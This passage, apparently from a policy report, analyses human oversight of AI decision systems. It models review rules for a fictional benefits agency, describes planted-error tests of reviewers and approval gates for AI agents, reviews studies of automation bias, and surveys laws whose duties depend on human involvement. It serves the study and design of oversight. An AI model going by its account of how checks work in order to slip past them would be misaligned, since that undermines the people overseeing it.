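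The agency can get more from the same reviewers by giving them a pile with more mistakes in it. It might send them only the refusals about which the system is least confident. Suppose the 6,000 least confident refusals include 800 wrong ones, twice as many as a random 6,000 would. Alternatively, the agency might send every letter at once and review a refusal only if the applicant asks. Suppose a quarter of the wrongly refused applicants ask, and a tenth of the correctly refused ones. With the same ten minutes and the same reviewers, the results are:

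| Refusals reviewed | Number | Hours a year | Wrong refusals fixed | Wrong refusals left | Correct refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the letter goes out | 30,000 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,400 |
| The least confident, before the letter goes out | 6,000 | 1,000 | 480 | 1,520 | 260 |
| Those where the applicant asks | 3,300 | 550 | 300 | 1,700 | 140 |

An hour spent reviewing the least confident refusals fixes twice as many mistakes as an hour spent reviewing all refusals, and the reviewers now fix more mistakes than they cause. But the agency leaves almost twice as many wrong refusals in place. Review on request takes the least reviewer time per correction, but it misses the 1,500 wrongly refused people who never ask, some of whom may be too ill or too confused by the letter. Those who do ask have already gone without money. The table is also too simple, because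 reviewers won't perform equally well on every group of cases. An applicant who appeals may bring new evidence, which makes the mistake easier to see, while reviewers may also struggle with the cases where the system's confidence is low.

The middle option works well only if the system's confidence is informative. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this for 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits. In a typical audit, the system had to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and state its confidence. The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, calculated how often a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The systems scored between 56% and 71%, so their confidence was useful, but there were still many mistakes among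 the cases they were sure about. One system, Gemini-3.1-Pro, used only five different confidence levels, which left few possible cutoffs.

The agency could also refer files with particular features, such as conflicting income records. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system proceeds, and if it has several, a person decides. Any of these rules can miss a mistake that the system makes confidently, so the agency should also send the reviewer a small random sample of the refusals that the rule would leave unreviewed.

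### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The 60% and 5% in these calculations are the figures the agency most needs and is least likely to know. Its ordinary records show how many refusals the caseworkers overturned, but not how many wrong refusals they read and confirmed.

A planted-error test can estimate the share of the system's mistakes that caseworkers catch. The agency takes old refusals that turned out to be wrong, perhaps after an appeal, and has a benefits lawyer confirm the correct outcome. It changes the names and dates and puts the files into the daily queue unmarked. The share of these refusals that the caseworkers overturn is the estimate. A supervisor has to remove each planted file before any letter or payment goes out.

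The planted files must be rare. If half of the queue were wrong, caseworkers would soon expect mistakes and look harder than usual, so the test would overstate how many they normally catch. One planted file a day would hardly change the agency's queue, raising the number of wrong refusals from about eight in 120 to nine in 121. Over a year, that makes 250 planted files. If caseworkers caught 60% of them, their true catch rate would probably lie between 54% and 66%. Individual scores would be much less precise, because each of three caseworkers would see only about 83 planted files.

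The planted files must also resemble real mistakes. A file that omits someone's second part-time job is a better test than a payslip with an absurd figure, which only shows whether reviewers are paying attention. Planted files can't test for kinds of mistake that nobody has discovered yet. To look for those, a lawyer could decide a random sample of confirmed refusals from scratch. On the agency's figures, about 15 in every 500 of these refusals would be wrong.

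To find out how often reviewers overturn correct refusals, which planted mistakes don't measure, the agency could have a lawyer re-examine one in ten of the year's 2,600 reversals. About 140 of those 260 would turn out to be wrong, and the agency would learn that its reviewers were making bad reversals as well as missing errors.

Caseworkers should know that the tests happen, but not which files are tests. If managers use the scores to punish individuals, caseworkers may protect themselves by overturning anything doubtful, which raises both the catch rate and the number of bad reversals. Asking why people missed a file is more useful, and time records help answer that question. The Colorado Department of Law proposes that deployers keep timestamps for each review, along with the evidence available to the reviewer and a written justification for the decision. If a caseworker closes most files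 in 40 seconds, the agency has a workload problem that more training won't solve.

The agency should also test whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the system. It could check how many of their overrides managers later cancelled, and hold a drill in which someone actually stops the system.

### Measuring the system and its reviewers together

*READY or Not* presents a method for testing an AI system and its reviewers as one unit. An organisation sets a target, such as 76% of cases right. It then looks for the cheapest rule for sending cases to a person that meets the target, and tests the rule on cases it did not use to choose it. When a person reviews only finished work, the overall success rate is

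*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

where *c* is the share of cases that go through without review, *a* is the system's success rate on those cases, and *h* is the success rate on the cases that go to a person. Chatrath and colleagues let an organisation either measure *h* or assume it. To measure it, the organisation sends the selected test cases through the real review process and counts how many come out right. The rule passes only if the overall success rate clears the target with a statistical margin for the luck of the sample.

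In their study, Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right. On that assumption, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person to meet the 76% target, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%. The two models were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but Sonnet 5 needed less review, largely because its confidence better predicted its mistakes.

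The study also reports how far below 90% reviewers' accuracy could fall before each rule failed. The rule for Sonnet 5 would still pass with reviewers who were right 67.7% of the time. For GPT-5.6-Luna, they had to be right 89% of the time, so an organisation using that system would have almost no margin if its reviewers did worse than expected. A third system, GLM-5.2, sent so few cases to a person (10.9%) that even perfect reviewers could not have made its rule pass. A deployer can compare these thresholds with the results of its own tests.

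But a high value of *h* can be misleading. When the agency's caseworkers review every refusal, they reach the right outcome in 27,800 of 30,000 cases, or 92.7%. That is better than the 90% in the study, but the system alone was right about 93.3% of those refusals. On the 6,000 refusals the system was least confident about, the same caseworkers are right 90.3% of the time and the system only 86.7%, so their review improves the outcomes even though *h* is lower. An agency should therefore compare its reviewers with the system on the same cases, and count wrong refusals and wrong approvals separately. Gaube and colleagues describe the most demanding aim of oversight as a combination that performs better than either the human or the AI alone. Reviewing every refusal would catch errors but fall short of that aim.

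### Agents that act faster than anyone can approve

So far the person has had one finished decision to consider, but an AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages. If the agency used an agent that took 20 actions on each application, it would take 8,000 actions a day. Approving each in 30 seconds would take 67 hours, or about nine people working full-time. Most of the actions they approved would be harmless, and that sort of work leads to learned carelessness. If the agent doesn't wait for an answer, the reviewers also lose causal power, because the action is over before they have read the request.

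The agency could slow the agent down, which Sterz and colleagues suggest as a way to help overseers follow a system, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the agent for. Limiting the agent's permissions avoids the problem for some actions. For example, the agent might be able to read files and draft letters but have no access to bank details or payments. This protection doesn't depend on anyone's attention, as long as the agency builds it into the agent's access rights and not just its instructions. It can still fail when permitted actions are harmful in combination. An agent that can both read claimants' files and send email can disclose a file to a stranger.

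A caseworker can also review actions in batches. The agent saves its proposed changes in a holding area, and she examines them together before they take effect. She might notice that 40 refusals cite the same missing document, which she could easily miss if she saw them one at a time over a week. But every change in the batch has to wait for her review, and she can approve them all with a single click.

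The agency could also require approval only for steps that it can't undo. The open-source agent framework that Chatrath and colleagues build on can already require approval for chosen actions and let a person interrupt or redirect the agent. If the agency required approval only for refusal letters, its caseworkers would have 120 requests a day instead of 8,000 and could spend ten minutes on each.

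It is not always obvious which steps belong on the list. The agency can restore an edited file from a backup, but it can't recall an email containing someone's medical details. It can correct a refusal next month, but the applicant may have missed the rent by then. A caseworker who approves only the last of 20 steps also depends on the 19 before it. If the agent misread a payslip at the third step, the final letter may still look reasonable, so the request for approval should include the documents and figures behind the letter.

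Testing is also harder with agents. If a person reviews only finished work, testers can save the system's results once and try many review rules on them. But an approval or refusal in the middle of a task changes what the agent does next, so Chatrath and colleagues require testers to run or simulate the agent with each approval rule in place. At the agency, testers would plant mistakes among the agent's intermediate steps and check whether the caseworkers stopped the agent before the letter went out.

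## How often human reviewers catch the system's errors

The agency assumed in its calculations that caseworkers would overturn 60% of wrong refusals and 5% of correct ones. Real reviewers vary too much for any published rate to replace these assumptions. In one experiment, inexperienced radiologists rated only about one mammogram in five correctly after a wrong suggestion. On a child-welfare hotline, staff kept investigating the most serious cases at the usual rate even when a software fault hid the risk from their screens. Most of the difference seems to come from what other information the reviewers had and how easily they could check the system's output.

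*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which studied that hotline, divides the errors of automation bias into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when a caseworker confirms a wrong refusal. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, such as conflicting income records in a file the system never referred to anyone. People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a system's good advice because they have seen it go wrong, so a high override rate can be as bad a sign as a low one.

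### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course on such models, which included judging their answers critically. Half the physicians had access to error-free advice, while the other half had access to advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

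The physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably nearer 28 points. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

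Whether this was automation bias is debatable. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, and a doctor with a misprinted textbook would also do worse than a doctor with a correct one. Some of the 14-point difference may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice harming the second. A third group without any advice would have separated the two effects, but the trial didn't have one.

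The source of the advice may not matter much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors who use AI, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

The name of the effect matters to the agency mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. A course on the limits of AI might correct excessive trust in machines, but it would do little for a caseworker who has no other way of telling that an income figure is wrong. The trial can't show how much such courses help because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken one.

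Studies that include an unaided comparison do find that AI errors can make reviewers less accurate. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without prompts and 39% with them. These were omission errors, in which readers overlooked cancers they would often have found alone. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than a clinic would see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another review, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations also reduced accuracy below its unaided level.

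The figure of one mammogram in five comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez also reviews. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

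The suggestions did not come from a real AI, and no patient depended on the readings. The 30% error rate was also far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and such frequent errors might have made the radiologists more wary. Because of these differences, the effect in a clinic could be larger or smaller than in the study.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found that medical students gained most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably distinguish between its helpful and harmful influence. An agency that gives the review job to its newest staff should expect them to have the same difficulty.

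### Warnings and explanations

One way to help reviewers is to tell them which outputs to distrust. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians, all with some AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in half of the cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is on medical tests, and a traffic-light signal showing how far to trust the advice on each case.

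The light showed the average rating from three language models of different families. According to Syfrah (2026), it turned red when that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy and green only when it reached 100%. Anything in between was orange, which the researchers hoped would keep physicians alert.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that warnings can help, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show whether the accuracy figure or the light raised their scores. The trial also measured the physicians' average reasoning score, not the share of errors they caught.

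The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to spot. The researchers had inserted them by hand, so the three models' own training would not have inclined them to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, models from different companies can make the same mistake, and a wrong answer then gets a green light. An agency could copy the idea by having a second system check each refusal, but it should first count how many known wrong refusals would have got a green light.

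Explanations are a more popular remedy, but their results are less consistent. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 real cases. Some worked alone, while others received a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two formats had no clear effect.

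Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support that very well. When the model was wrong, radiologists shown its step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases. Those shown a bare diagnosis did so in 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the short text around it was correct. The step-by-step format also made the model more accurate, with 80% of diagnoses right against 75% for the bare format. In cases where the model's correctness was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, although another analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured it. Its main benefit may have been to make correct diagnoses more frequent and more convincing.

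The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. Doctors use such lists to keep considering alternatives, so a designer might easily have chosen this format as the safest.

Earlier work also gives little reason to rely on explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians with a systematically biased AI were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, an improvement that was not statistically significant. For people without medical training, explanations can help or hurt, because a fluent explanation makes even a mistaken conclusion more persuasive. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which explanations from a language model raised lay participants' accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and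 lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong.

### Recruiters and lenders with a biased system

In the medical experiments, reviewers had to find mistakes in single cases, but a reviewer may also have to stop a system from treating one group of people worse than another. Researchers at the European Commission tested this with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

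The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well. About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed the marks that each applicant gained or lost for gender.

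The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

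The advice still changed who the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic model turned it into a preference for men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals gave both models the same small weight, so some of the discrimination affected their choices. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations can't rely on individual overseers to prevent discrimination.

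This experiment was a game played for a few euros, and real recruiters know more about applicants than six characteristics. Results from a real recruitment service are more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of CVs and contact suitable people. For each vacancy, a recruiter could check a list of candidates recommended by an AI system or skip it and search by hand. Recruiters working without the AI produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. Those who checked the AI's list first and then searched for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

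At Jobindex, the database hides each candidate's name, photo and gender, so recruiters can't easily favour men or women. They can also add candidates the AI overlooked, whereas the professionals in the Commission's study could only choose between two candidates. The recruiters decided when to use the AI's list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies where they used it may already have differed from the rest. Kaya works for Jobindex. The study measured gender balance among suitable candidates, but a balanced list can still leave out the best one.

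### Staff who overrode mistaken scores

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch errors in real work comes from an accidental fault in a risk-scoring system used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, staff on the county's child-welfare hotline saw a risk score from 1 to 20 when deciding whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. If the estimated risk that a child would have to leave home scored 18 or more, the case was flagged "mandatory", and staff could skip the investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

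The county later discovered that the software had been misreading some of the data, for example by returning a zero where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that staff should have seen and compared them with the scores they saw and with what they did.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Among cases that should have had a mandatory flag, they investigated about the same share however low the displayed score was.

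The investigators' later findings suggest that the staff were right. Among families with scores of 11 to 15 whom staff chose to investigate, more than half of those with an underestimated score went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff also took the tool into account. After its introduction they investigated 71% of the highest-risk cases, up from 58%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

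There are limits to what the fault can reveal. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The "right" score was also only the one the model would have produced from correct data, so the study shows that staff noticed errors in the inputs, and says less about errors in the model itself. And staff overrode 43% of the mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, which is a modest difference. The agency's fictional caseworkers were 12 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a correct one. (The comparison is rough, because a family with a mistaken flag may still have needed an investigation.)

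The Swedish mammography trial is much larger, and it randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two screening methods. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compares radiologists who had AI support with the usual pair of radiologists without it. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Epocrates reports that 98.5% of healthy women got the all-clear in both groups. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), though that difference could be chance. Sánchez reports that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI.

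Gommers and colleagues measured the radiologists and the AI as a team, so their trial doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught. A team can find more cancers overall even if the AI makes readers worse at finding the ones it misses. Suppose the AI misses ten of every 100 cancers, and readers' detection of those ten drops by 32 percentage points, as in the British eye-tracking study. Readers would then miss about three more cancers, but they would make up for this if their detection of the other 90 improved by only 3.6 percentage points.

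Some evidence also suggests that doctors don't simply copy AI in everyday work. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), another randomised trial in real clinics, researchers did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had chatbot support from the notes of doctors who didn't. However, the trial did not test whether the doctors would have spotted a mistake.

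### When the system is better than the reviewer

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared them using Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be averaged. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

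That average combines two opposite results. People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one set of experiments, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with help, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. The suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

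Since those experiments, AI has become better than people at many more tasks. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. According to Sánchez, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance, even though GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Microsoft has since tested doctors against a system called MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes as imitating a panel of physicians with different approaches. In the first comparison, the system solved 85% of difficult published cases and 21 doctors solved 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that the doctors worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. Microsoft AI's newer study, *Building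 Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), let doctors use reference materials. The doctors and the system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 83% of the very hard cases and the doctors on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Suppose one of those doctors had to review the system's diagnoses of the emergency cases. If she replaced each one with her own, accuracy would fall from 80% to 47%. The agency's caseworkers only had to pick out the wrong refusals, but she also has to replace each wrong diagnosis with the correct one. If she changes a share *a* of the wrong diagnoses and a share *b* of the right ones, her review helps only when

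*a*/*b* > (1 − *p*)/(*p* × *q*)

where *p* is the share of the system's diagnoses that are wrong and *q* is the chance that her replacement is right. With *q* at 1, this is the threshold for the agency's refusals. For the emergency cases, with *p* at 0.20 and *q* at 0.47, she must be about 8.5 times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one. For the very hard cases the figure is 13.6. Both thresholds are probably too low, since a case that defeats the system is likely to be harder than average for her as well.

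A doctor in this position adds little by diagnosing the patient again, but she can add more by checking the facts the diagnosis depends on. In a simulation, the system can get any information the doctor can. In a hospital, she might notice that a test result belongs to another patient, or learn from a relative that the patient stopped taking a drug last week. She can also ask what the patient wants, which a score for diagnostic accuracy doesn't measure.

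An organisation first has to establish that its system is better on its own cases, because reviewers may not notice if it isn't. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw those alerts one patient at a time, which may have made the overall error rate hard to notice.

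### Conditions under which review has worked

The Allegheny hotline staff had evidence that did not pass through the faulty software. They heard the calls, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct information about a family. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe this was a main reason for the good results, but they base that on their analysis and on conversations with county staff, because they couldn't test it by varying the conditions. If the agency's caseworkers see only the income figure that the system extracted, they can't catch errors the way the hotline staff did.

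Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the evidence, if checking takes too long. The physicians in Pakistan had the whole case in front of them and still did worse with flawed advice. Sánchez suggests this is because checking a proposed diagnosis takes a doctor almost as much thinking as making a new one, whereas a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer can check a refusal in a minute if it cites a particular payslip and amount, but could need all morning if it cites "unstable income".

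Reviewers also do better if they form a view before they see the system's answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which people, even physicians, deferred more to the AI's recommendation if they saw it first.

The hotline staff also had the advantage of having learned to make these decisions before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Experienced staff may also lose some of their skill. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one bowel growth that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in examinations they did without AI was 22.4%. A change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop, and no one knows whether the loss is permanent.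 The agency could guard against such a loss by having caseworkers decide a few applications each week without the system.

People also need to find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session and never learned the right answers. Only ten studies included feedback, and in those, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). In the rest, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

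The contrast was sharper in studies that gave explanations, where *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may be why explanations have a mixed record, since people can't learn which ones to believe until they see how the cases turn out. But none of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback, and few of the results came from studies with both feedback and explanations, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly. Feedback is slow in a benefits office, where most people never appeal and appeals may take months. The planted files that the agency uses to test its caseworkers could provide faster feedback if supervisors went through the answers with them every week.

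Finally, staff have to feel free to disagree with the system and know when they should. In Allegheny County they could depart from the score, though some departures needed a supervisor's signature. In follow-up interviews for the European Commission's study, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An agency that wants caseworkers to correct wrong refusals should therefore say so in their instructions and give examples. The instructions might say, for instance, that a caseworker must overturn a refusal for excess income if the payslips show that the claimant earned less than the limit.

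## When having a human reviewer exempts a system from other checks

Even well-instructed caseworkers with good evidence miss some wrong refusals. Several laws nevertheless exempt organisations from other duties when a person is involved in the decision. An organisation may have to warn people, explain the decision or have the software tested if the software decides alone, but some or all of those duties do not apply if a person decides with the software's help.

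Suppose the benefits agency had to send a notice and an explanation to everyone its system refused automatically. It could instead have a caseworker spend an hour a day approving the 120 daily refusals, at 30 seconds each, and argue that the duty no longer applied. The approvals would take 250 hours a year, compared with 5,000 for a ten-minute review of every refusal. Whether this argument would succeed depends on how the law defines the human's role.

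### Four laws that depend on the human's part

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. On a literal reading of "solely", none of these protections apply to an agency's refusals if a caseworker clicks "confirm" on each one. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, but its draft kept the word "solely".

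New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that assesses candidates for hiring or promotion. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year, publish a summary, and give candidates ten business days' notice. The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which the department's rules define as relying on the tool's score alone, giving the score more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

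An employer can therefore escape the law without anyone checking the tool's output. If the score counts for 40% of a candidate's mark and an interview for 60%, the law doesn't apply to that decision. Screening is harder to exempt, because an employer that cuts 1,000 applicants to 50 by score alone relies on nothing else at that stage, even if managers interview all 50. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes in NYC's AI Bias Audit* (2024), a law firm's briefing, confirms that employers fall outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role. It also describes two state bills that would have covered any tool that assists a decision. Few employers have published an audit, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the others are exempt and which are breaking the law.

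California sets a more demanding test in its privacy rules, which apply to businesses and not to public agencies. The rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decisions about credit, housing, education, jobs or healthcare. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, set out what a human reviewer must do to take a decision outside that definition. The reviewer must:

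- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

Without such a reviewer, a business has to tell people before it uses the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how it used the technology on them. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. According to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), a business with a fully automated system may not have to offer an opt-out if it provides a qualifying appeal to a person.

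An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency narrowed the definition to focus on a higher-risk use and to make compliance simpler. Critics objected that businesses would escape the rules through "glancing" human involvement, as they said employers had done in New York City. In *FSOR Appendix B*, the agency replied that businesses can't certify themselves out of the rules, and that analysing an output includes devoting the necessary time and resources to it. But it declined to add a requirement for sufficient time and resources to the definition, where it would have been easier to enforce.

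Having a human reviewer doesn't exempt an employer from every California rule. Francis and Gluck point out that the state's civil rights rules on automated hiring apply even when a human makes the final decision, as long as the system influences or supports that decision. An employer with a capable reviewer could avoid the privacy notice and still be liable for discrimination.

The US exemption for clinical software depends on what the software is designed to let a doctor do. Software that counts as a medical device is regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can require evidence before it goes on sale. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that advises health professionals from the device category. Such software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they need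 not rely primarily on it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of these criteria. Because the statute refers to the software's intended purpose, a product can qualify even if doctors rarely look at the reasoning.

The January 2026 guidance, which replaced a 2022 version, loosened one condition. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment recommendations. The FDA will now also decline to regulate software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if it meets the other criteria. This change may matter less than it seems, because in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, a list of five diagnoses misled doctors more than a single diagnosis did.

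The FDA still regulates software for urgent decisions. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, explains that the guidance now deals with urgency under the independent-review criterion. The FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. This limit is sensible because a doctor who has to act at once can't do the checking that justifies the exemption.

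### Attempts to close the gap

European regulators rejected the literal reading of "solely" soon after the GDPR appeared. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The UK regulator has also advised that a decision still falls under Article 22 if someone has just "rubber-stamped" it. The agency's 30-second approvals would probably fail this test. But Green found that policies calling for meaningful involvement gave no standard for recognising it, though California and Colorado have since written definitions.

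In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice rejected another argument for avoiding Article 22, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her the score and a general outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

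The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA would have said that it decided nothing, and the lender usually doesn't know how the score works. An organisation that supplies scores therefore isn't exempt merely because its customer has a human reviewer. If the benefits agency's caseworkers followed the software firm's score in nearly every case, the firm might be making automated decisions too. The court didn't give a figure for "strongly", though. The case also concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so it is less clear how far the reasoning applies when an organisation scores people for its own staff.

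Colorado has moved furthest from making coverage depend on whether a human takes part. Its new law covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. A system can fall under the law even if a human carefully makes the final decision. The deployer still has to give notice, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days and keep records for three years. The law firm Ogletree notes, however, that the "materially influences" test is harder to meet than the "substantial factor" test in the state's 2024 act, which the new law replaced.

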